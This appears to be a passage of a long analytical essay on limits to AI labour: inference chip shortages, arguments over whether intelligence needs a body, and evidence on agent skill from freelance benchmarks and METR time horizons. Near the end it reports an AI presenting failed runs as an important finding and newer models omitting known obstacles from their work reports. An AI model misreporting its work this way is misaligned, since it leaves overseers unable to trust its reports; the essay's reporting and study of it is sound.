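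Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output from both its hardware and its usage. OpenAI had inference hardware equivalent to about 480,000 H100 chips, which could do around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so this hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter as many tokens again for the API, usage came to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

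The number of tokens in a day of human work is much less certain. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also used software tasks that the research organisation METR had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

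| What one worker-day is assumed to take | Workers that OpenAI's hardware equals |
|---|---|
| 240,000 tokens, from the speed of human thought | 80 million |
| 0.8 million tokens, the low figure from software tasks | 24 million |
| 8 million tokens, the high figure from software tasks | 2.4 million |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second, to match a human brain | about 100,000 |

Epoch AI combined the two token methods to get a very rough median of 7 million, more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer.

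The last row of the table shows an older method, which divides available computing power by that of a brain. Epoch AI describes its own estimate as around 500 times larger, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000.

Most of the gap comes from how much computing each method allows for one worker. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain needs about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. GPT-5 could do a day's worth of METR's software tasks with between 8 × 10¹⁶ and 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 18 to 1,000 times less. A factor of three comes from running each worker for 24 hours in the brain method but only eight in the token method. The brain method also includes the computing needed to match everything a brain does, including seeing and moving, while the token method counts only what a model uses to finish a particular task. Nobody knows exactly how much computation a brain does, so the brain-based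 estimate is also very uncertain.

One copy running on a rack may do more or less work than one of these workers. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3 million tokens a day. By the figures in the table, that could be less than half of one person's daily work or as much as 13 people's.

Other estimates are mostly of how many copies a developer could run on the hardware that trained the model. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, calculated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 this way, each writing 10 tokens a second. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested that future systems able to do most human work could amount to perhaps 100 million human equivalents. For similar systems, Amodei expected millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. These forecasts depend on how much hardware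 a developer will have and how much computing each copy will need.

Supporters expect demand to use up whatever hardware exists, partly because AI can do some work for much less than people charge. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 could do the same job for $1 to $10. At those prices, employers would have reason to give AI every suitable task, and the chips would run out long before the tasks did.

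### Objections and replies

A shortage of hardware reduces the volume of AI work and raises its price, but doesn't change what the systems are capable of. The programmers who couldn't subscribe to GitHub's assistant in April were missing a service that already worked. Supporters reply that a shortage can also lower the quality of what people get. Anthropic lowered a default setting for how its model thinks several weeks before it introduced peak-hour limits. Providers can also send questions to smaller, cheaper models, as Heim points out, and people then get worse answers than the company's best model would have given. This reply has some force for ordinary users, but more chips for inference would only give them the quality of the best existing model.

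Efficiency may matter more than the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Small models can therefore do tasks that recently needed large ones. Kimi K2.6 nearly matched the performance GPT-5 had reached about nine months earlier. It cost $4 per million output tokens, compared with about $30 for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. If demand stayed at last year's level, a shrinking share of the hardware could meet it.

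But people tend to find new uses when tokens become cheaper. Even DeepSeek, which is known for low-cost models, was rationing them in November. Between late August and late November, Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% while the rent for a B200 rose by 48%. If cheaper tokens had simply reduced the need for chips, rents should have fallen. Other things, such as purchases for training, may have raised rents, so this is only weak evidence that efficiency increases total demand for hardware, but it does suggest that efficiency had not yet ended the shortage.

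An AI developer's shortage of chips can be a matter of money and contracts, even when factories cannot make chips any faster. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest did other work, such as choosing the advertisements and posts people see on social media. Anthropic was able to raise its limits within weeks because SpaceX agreed to rent it chips that already existed.

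Epoch AI argues that this reserve may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI hardware and quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's total supply. That supply is still growing quickly, but less quickly than before. Epoch AI reports that new capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

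Epoch AI acknowledges that the worker estimates cover only tasks that AI can already do. Seven million digital workers can't replace seven million employees if each job includes some tasks the model can't finish. That estimate also doesn't include the time people spend checking the results, or show that there is enough suitable work to keep all the digital workers busy.

Supporters of the capacity view can answer that better models make hardware scarcer. Every copy of a model gains a new skill at once, so the number of tasks people want to give them can jump within weeks, while new chip factories take years to build. That is roughly what happened in early 2026, when agents became good enough for much more coding work and companies ran short of chips. But the improvement in skill came first, and capacity then limited the extra work this made possible.

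## The case that intelligence needs a body

More hardware lets people use AI for more of what it can already do. But if intelligence needs a body, adding hardware won't close the gap in an AI system's thinking, because every copy has the same gap. A program on a server can't lift a cup, and it may also miss something when it reasons about cups, or even about abstract subjects such as prime numbers.

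Some people think any intelligence needs a body, which would limit what today's AI can become. Others think a body is helpful, because a system that acts in the world can learn some things faster or with fewer resources than one that only reads about them. Still others think a mind like ours comes from having a body like ours. If they are right, AI without a body will be unlike us, but it could still do much useful work.

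### Skill without rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s, when most programs applied explicit rules to symbols. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) drew on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that learning and skilful action, the two most basic kinds of intelligent behaviour, don't depend on representations in the mind or brain. A learner driver may follow a rule about what speed to change gear at, while an experienced driver responds to the sound and feel of the engine. On Dreyfus's account, the experienced driver has no stored description of how to drive, only increasingly refined dispositions to respond to what the situation calls for.

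In this account, the body matters because it shapes what a person perceives. Another of Dreyfus's papers, *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, discusses Merleau-Ponty's example of mountains, which are tall, passable or impassable for us because of what our bodies can do. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus*, he concluded that a device with human-like intelligence would need a body more or less like ours and an upbringing in a society more or less like ours.

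Dreyfus argued that human-like intelligence needs a body, and his case was strongest against programs made of written rules. A modern neural network learns from examples, and its weights are more like the dispositions Dreyfus described than like a rulebook. An AI system can therefore avoid his objection to rules without having a body.

*Intelligence without representation*, a 1991 paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes robots with several layers of control. The lowest layer made the robot avoid obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. The robot didn't need a central model of the room because it could look again. Brooks also argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that sense and move well, but only a tiny fraction of that time to add language and expert reasoning. He inferred that sensing and moving are the hard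 part and that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can do both.

Brooks's argument was mainly about where AI research should start, and AI has since developed in the opposite order. Language models could write essays and computer programs while robots still struggled with housework. A supporter of Brooks could answer that the models skipped the hard part by learning from text written by people with bodies. If so, an AI system can benefit from other creatures' bodies without having its own. *Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply by computer scientist Oren Etzioni, argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposed software environments such as operating systems and databases instead. Today's coding agents work in such environments.

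### How words get their meaning

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry would lead to more symbols you couldn't read. If you already knew another language, you might eventually succeed, as codebreakers sometimes do, by relying on that language and your knowledge of the world. But if Chinese were your first language, Harnad thinks you would go from symbol to symbol forever without learning what any of them meant. He argues that a program that only manipulates symbols according to their shape is in the same position.

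Harnad's solution builds meaning from the senses upward. A system first forms internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, such as the many shapes that horses cast on a retina. It then learns which features reliably distinguish horses from everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once it has some names of this kind, it can combine them:

zebra = horse & stripes

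Somebody who could recognise horses and stripes, but had never seen a zebra, could identify one from the description "a horse with stripes". Most words can therefore get their meaning from other words, as long as some words are connected directly to experience.

Under this argument, a system needs sensors and a way to sort what they detect, which is less of a body than people often assume. Harnad suggested neural networks for the sorting. He thinks symbols become connected to objects through a history of interacting with them, so a camera that only watches might not be enough. But his test is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, which it could do without hunger, skin or legs. He adds that even passing the test wouldn't guarantee that the symbols mean anything to the system subjectively.

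People disagree about whether the dictionary argument applies to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, points out that Harnad's target was symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules. But a model trained only on text has still seen only symbols. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) therefore treats text as ungrounded, and Farkaš, Vavrečka and Wermter (2025), in *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?*, say that language models face Harnad's problem. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues instead that symbols may well get their meaning from other symbols.

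That reply is worth taking seriously partly because a huge body of text contains far more clues than a dictionary. People mention neighbouring cities together, describe journeys between them and complain about their weather, and all these sentences have to fit the same map. Ma and Narayanan cite experiments in which language models had developed internal representations of space and time. Researchers could estimate where a city lies from the numbers inside a model as it processed the city's name. A critic can accept this and still say that the numbers refer to real cities only because people interpret them that way. The two sides disagree about whether grounding requires direct contact with things or only an internal structure that reliably matches them.

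The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson think that the body shapes even concepts that seem unrelated to it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarises their 1999 claim that people build abstract concepts from bodily experience through systematic metaphors. For example, we say that prices rise and that we grasp an idea. A child who pours water into a glass sees the level go up as the amount grows, and later uses "up" for amounts that have no height.

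If Lakoff and Johnson are right, they have explained how people came to think abstractly, but there may be other routes to the same abilities. Writing is full of the bodily metaphors they describe, so a model can learn how "rise" relates to "more" without ever pouring water and watching the level go up.

### Recent versions of the argument

Several researchers have restated the case since language models became fluent. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, hypothesises that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. Its main evidence is that all agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. The report also describes an evolutionary continuity between the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees and that of humans.

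This evidence is weaker than it looks. All these creatures are also made of living cells, but that doesn't prove that intelligence needs cells. Bakshi thinks AI lacks several requirements of general intelligence, but acknowledges that researchers have only one example, human intelligence, and must separate what any intelligence needs from what ours happens to have.

The workshop report's definition of an embodied system includes simulated ones, so a program with a virtual body in a virtual world could qualify as embodied. Fellous and colleagues also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that embodiment may be the key to "actual" general intelligence. If a system could do everything a generally intelligent person does at a desk and still count as a simulation, no achievement of that kind could refute the hypothesis.

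Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who contributed a statement to the same report, distinguishes automating economically valuable work from building a human-like mind. He thinks a human-like mind would need some form of embodiment for grounding, and would also need to learn continually and imagine outcomes without putting them into words. But he expects systems without these features to give any person the equivalent of a large virtual workforce. On his view, lacking a body makes AI less like us but doesn't prevent it from doing most of the work people want from it.

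In Freethink's *Does AI need a "body" to become truly intelligent?*, Meta research scientist Akshara Rai says that AI without physical embodiment "can never be truly intelligent", because a system has to interact with the world and observe the results. But the same article describes how Meta trains virtual robots in simulated homes, where they also act and observe the results. Rai's reason supports the need for interaction, but it would take a further argument to show that the interaction has to be physical.

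#### Hunger, fatigue and other internal states

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, shift attention from external embodiment, which means interacting with the world, to internal embodiment, which means continuously monitoring and regulating one's own state. Their argument appeared in *Neuron* in 2026, and McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, presents it as a case for better reasoning and greater safety. Human bodies keep temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow ranges, and a person whose body fails to do this dies. Signals from inside the body therefore matter to the person in a way that the colour of a passing car usually doesn't.

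Kadambi and colleagues think AI needs something similar to generalise as well as people do and to behave well towards them. Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, says in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors. Kadambi and colleagues cite experiments in which simple artificial agents helped one another only when the designers linked their internal states, so that one agent's distress affected the other. They also propose tests in which a model would have to keep its simulated energy and temperature stable, even when resting or looking for food conflicted with its assigned task.

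The linked agents are suggestive, but they are much simpler than language models. UCLA Health explains that the internal states could be persistent signals for uncertainty, processing load and confidence. A program on a server could track all three, so the remedy doesn't require a living body or even a robot. The argument is therefore about how models are designed, and someone could accept all of it without believing that intelligence needs a physical body.

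#### A child's eyes and a model's text

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues from the amount of data. By the age of four, he estimates, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes. A large language model that trains on 30 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, receives about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has taken in as much data in four years as the model gets from text that would take a person well over 100,000 years to read.

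LeCun compares the bytes a child takes in through vision with the bytes of text used to train a language model, and concludes that text alone won't lead to human-level AI. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next. LeCun regards this repetition as an advantage, since a network can learn from regular patterns. Even if he is right, the comparison shows the value of sensory data, which a camera can collect without a body, and doesn't measure what hunger or movement might contribute.

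### People who lack a sense or the use of their limbs

People born blind also pose a problem for the comparison, because they receive none of the visual data in LeCun's sum and still become fully intelligent adults. In a 1985 book, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described how a blind child learned words for seeing. The girl used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When they asked her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. She had found a sensible meaning for a visual word that reflected how her own body explored things. Her case suggests that experience shapes meaning, even though understanding doesn't require sight.

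Intelligence doesn't seem to require movement either. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, never walk unaided but typically have normal intelligence. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. Across eight experiments, these people could generally recognise, predict and remember other people's arm movements as well as anyone else. This is a problem for a theory that Kadambi and colleagues use, that we understand other people's actions by mapping them onto our own ability to move.

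These cases show that no single sense or limb is necessary for intelligence, but not that intelligence is possible without a body, because everyone in them had a living body with other senses and grew up among people who talked to them. They also don't weaken the argument about internal states, since people who are blind or paralysed still get hungry and tired.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan base their case for grounding without a body on five published definitions of intelligence. They argue that an agent with four properties would satisfy all five.

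| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why it doesn't need a body, according to Ma and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, to rank some states above others | A digital environment can supply difficult goals |
| Prediction | No | Language models predict text from its statistics |
| Understanding cause and effect | Yes | An agent can act in software and observe the results |
| Learning from experience | Yes, to tell good results from bad | Programs have mastered chess and Go by trial and error |

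On motivation, Ma and Narayanan have to answer the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, one of Kadambi's coauthors, who holds that rational thought depends on the body's regulation of itself to stay alive. They reply that survival is just a very difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that another goal of similar difficulty could take its place. This works if motivation means pursuing a goal effectively. Such a goal doesn't give the system anything to care about, but they regard caring as a human property that intelligence doesn't require. Anyone who thinks intelligence does require caring is rejecting their definition of intelligence.

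The step about prediction is well supported, since language models already predict text very well. The step about cause and effect holds in digital environments, where a coding agent can change a program, run it again, and learn which change caused a failure. But this teaches the agent about software, and it could still not know why a glass breaks.

Programs have learned to play chess and Go from experience without a body, although both games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Today's language models can learn this way only in part. As Fellous and colleagues point out, a model's weights don't change while people use it, so anything it learns during use has to go into its context or into notes. Ma and Narayanan need only show that some agent without a body could learn from experience, as the game-playing programs did.

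Even if each property can exist without a body, it doesn't follow that one agent could have all four. Ma and Narayanan address this with a thought experiment. An agent on a server has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It finds websites where it can sell code fixes, builds small software tools to sell, compares what each activity earns and does more of whatever pays best. A cooperative person transfers money and passes the checks that keep bots out, but contributes no ideas. The agent relies on that person's body, but this matters little if the question is where the thinking happens. The thought experiment makes a mind without a body plausible, though only a working system could prove that one is possible.

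Ma and Narayanan's other conclusion, that grounding is necessary, is less secure. Four properties can be enough for intelligence without each being required. They deal with this partly by defining intelligence as having all four, and partly by arguing that prediction, the only property that needs no grounding, can't satisfy any of the five definitions alone. They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

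They still expect AI to arise first in systems with bodies, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also concede that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, the sense of how objects behave that lets a person see that a stack of plates is about to fall. In principle, they say, a system could learn this from enough images and sound, and AI systems have learned some physical concepts, including gravity, from visual data alone. They therefore consider a body unnecessary for intelligence in general but possibly very helpful for understanding the physical world.

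### What models know about bodies and space

If bodily experience matters, models without it should do worst on concepts that involve the body. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in Nature Human Behaviour. They had language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated on many scales. These scales included how pleasant the thing is, how strongly people experience it by touch or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it.

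The models agreed with people most on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and least on motor ones, which is the order that supporters of embodiment would predict. But models that had also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision, so images narrowed part of the gap without giving the models a body. The study also measured how closely the models resemble people, not how well they reason. A model might misjudge how much people use their fingers with a flower and still know a lot about botany.

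Kadambi and colleagues describe a test in which AI models view a point-light display, which shows a human figure as about a dozen dots at the main joints. Even newborn babies respond to such a display as a person. Google's Gemini 2.0 described one as a constellation. Later versions did much better with the upright figure, but all three models in the test (OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) failed when it was rotated by 20 degrees. According to UCLA Health, the researchers' explanation is that people recognise the figure because they have spent their lives moving their own bodies.

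These failures don't establish that the lack of a body caused them. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better model designs to overcome such limitations. If pictures and computing power are enough to fix the problem, the lack of a body didn't make the task impossible. The results are also from October 2025, so they can't show how the models of late 2026 perform.

Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, went further and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 control of a body, a small two-wheeled robot with a camera and no sense of touch. At each step the model received a still picture, along with all the earlier pictures and its earlier reasoning. It then chose one command, either to drive forward or backward for a certain time or to turn by a certain angle. The robot carried out the command and sent back a new picture, and the cycle repeated until the model declared the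 mission accomplished.

The first task was to find a toy penguin and touch it. The model succeeded in four of five trials, and in the other the robot got stuck against a table leg that it couldn't feel. The second task was to knock the penguin over, and the model fully succeeded in two of five trials. In a third trial it found the penguin but couldn't knock it over, and in the other two it never found the penguin.

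Individual runs are more informative than these totals. In one, the robot drove 60 centimetres towards a toy penguin slightly to its left and lost sight of it. The model inferred that the penguin was now off to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees that way. Later in the same run, it lost the penguin again, noticed a different one in the distance and went after that instead. In a trial of the second task, the model backed the robot away after a collision to see whether the penguin had fallen, saw that it hadn't, and hit it again. The model also drove clumsily, often approaching in a spiral because it moved forward before lining up with the target.

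Spinelli and Martins see this as a challenge to the view that physical understanding requires a body. Ten trials with one model are too few to say how reliable the ability is, and the experiment included no other model or human driver for comparison. Spinelli and Martins also assume that GPT-5.1 had no training in simulated environments or with robots, which the experiment couldn't check. If that assumption is right, a model with no bodily experience could still work out where an unseen object was after it had moved, which counts against the strongest claim about physical intuition. The spirals and the confusion over the second penguin are consistent with the weaker claim that practice with a body would help.

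### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics is a good test of whether abstract reasoning needs a body, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what produced it. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967, and Dreyfus argued in 1965 that forecasts of this kind would fail. Dreyfus was right about the date, but in November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859.

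This refutes the claim that hard abstract reasoning needs a body, and it also counts against more moderate positions. For example, Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, listed embodiment among the essential ingredients of humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't a scientific theory, but it is surely a comparable intellectual achievement.

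Supporters of embodiment can reply that AI learned mathematics from people. Mathematicians speak of curves that approach a line and points that lie close together, and Lakoff and Johnson would trace such ideas to bodies moving through space. If so, bodies may have been necessary to invent these concepts, but the system that used them to prove something no person had proved didn't need a body to do so.

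Someone could also reply that the AI produced a proof without understanding it, but they would have to explain what understanding adds. If it adds the ability to solve new and difficult problems, the AI has shown that ability. If it adds an inner experience of what numbers mean, lacking it needn't limit what AI can do in mathematics.

Skill in mathematics doesn't show that AI has good physical intuition. Someone can reason well about primes and have no idea whether a full bucket will tip over. Mathematics also gives a system unusually clear feedback, whereas a designer can't use a proof checker to find out whether a handle will feel awkward after an hour's use.

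A fairer test of physical intuition would train two similar models on the same amount of data, with part of one model's data coming from acting through a real or simulated body, and then compare them on desk work, such as predicting whether a stack of boxes will fall or finding the impossible step in a set of assembly instructions. If the model without a body needed ten times as much data to do equally well, its lack of a body would make learning less efficient but would not prevent it. If it stopped improving before it matched the other model, however much data it received, that would be evidence of a limit.

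## The case that the main limit is the skill of each system

A lot of paid work happens entirely on a computer. Someone who edits videos or draws floor plans receives files from a client and sends files back, so an AI system doesn't need a body to do the job. It also doesn't need thousands of copies, because one project takes a few agents at most. If AI still does most of this work badly, a missing body or a shortage of chips isn't the obvious explanation. People who think skill is the main limit attribute the failures to each system, which often fails to detect its own mistakes, learns little from doing a job, and often can't tell good work from bad.

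### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. The projects came from 358 people on Upwork, who supplied the brief, the input files and their own finished work. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge.

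Three human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the success rate is 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The leaderboard has no scores for newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

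One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts by AI, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional. Another client wanted a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. At launch, Scale AI found amateurish work in 45.6% of failures and incomplete work, such as missing files or truncated videos, in 35.7%.

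A lack of computing power explains few of these failures. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours, with a powerful chip if it needed one, and the Center for AI Safety set the budgets ($50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5) so that few projects would reach them. Part of the rise since launch comes from better tools and from budgets above the original $30, but Fable 5 still fails on about five projects in six.

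More copies of Fable 5 would do little for a client whose project is one of those five, apart from any gain from repeated attempts. For a company with an endless supply of projects, twice as many copies would produce twice as many acceptable deliverables. But somebody would have to look through about six deliverables to find each good one, compared with 40 at the launch score.

Supporters of embodiment could answer that a system without a body is bound to be poor at designing rings and bathrooms, because it has never handled an object or walked through a room. The index's results can't rule this out for 3D design. But the lack of a body is a poor explanation for missing files and truncated videos, and models that still have no body have improved quickly at 3D work.

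### A research organisation's own work

A freelance project comes with a complete brief, which makes it easier than many jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on tests like the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools for themselves. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

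The models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job. They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing.

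*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up, tested the two newest models and four others, and none met the standard. But Epoch AI had already removed one task from the original set, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

### Time horizons

METR measures a model's skill by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons refer to the time a person needs, and the model may take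 far less.

In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) reports an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, also from early 2026.

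Exact figures for later models are hard to find because the models became too capable for the test to measure. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By September, the best models were completing nearly all of METR's long tasks, and METR could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours (Ballerano, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*). Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

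The trend is more certain than any single horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. They also depend on the analysis. A correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

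Equal multiples of a time horizon don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Horizons in everyday work are much shorter. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. After an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculates that the benchmark trend would predict horizons 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

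Part of this gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a full factor of ten, agents still do three to four times worse at work than you would expect from the benchmark, probably because real tasks are messier and harder to score.

Outside software, AI may not have a time horizon. On the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate is no lower on tasks that take people longer. AI can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet it can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly.

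### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because each step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose that a task has n steps, that one wrong step ruins it, and that an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. The two agents would look almost the same on any single step, but the first has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and the second a 693-step task. Making a tenth as many errors therefore allows tasks ten times as long, which is one way time horizons can grow quickly while each step improves only a little.

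The formula assumes that every error is fatal. People make mistakes all the time in long projects and still finish them, because they notice that something is wrong and go back. If an agent catches and repairs a share r of its errors, only the remaining share can ruin the task:

chance of success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

| Errors that the agent repairs | Chance of finishing 100 steps at 99% each |
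|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Repairing nine out of ten errors helps almost as much as making a tenth as many. It helps somewhat less because repairs take extra steps that can themselves go wrong, and an agent can't take back an email or recover a file that it deleted without a backup.

METR's results also don't fit the simple formula. If GPT-5 had made fatal errors at a constant rate, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes. On tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, a constant rate would give a success rate of 6%, while a curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's two horizons, gives about 24%. So GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than the formula predicts, and probably better on long ones. Repairing errors could help explain the better results on long tasks, but the same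 pattern would appear if a model could do some tasks every time and others never, whatever their length.

A result for GPT-6.2 Astra raises the same question. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, it would be right on about 91% of attempts. But it may instead always get some questions right and never get others right, and trying again wouldn't help with those.

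An agent can only fix errors it notices. The Center for AI Safety found that agents are too optimistic about their own work, so it added a second agent as a critic, which improved the results. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out.

But a critic will miss many of the worker's mistakes if both lack the same skills. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people on the overall success rate of older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people would have rejected at least 65% of the work it passed. To see that the bathroom picture was fake, for example, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, and agents are still bad at using such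 software.

Noticing a problem isn't always enough. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra noticed that runs were returning no answer but misunderstood why. An agent may also fail to report a problem, which makes it harder for a person or another agent to step in. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

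### Learning on the job

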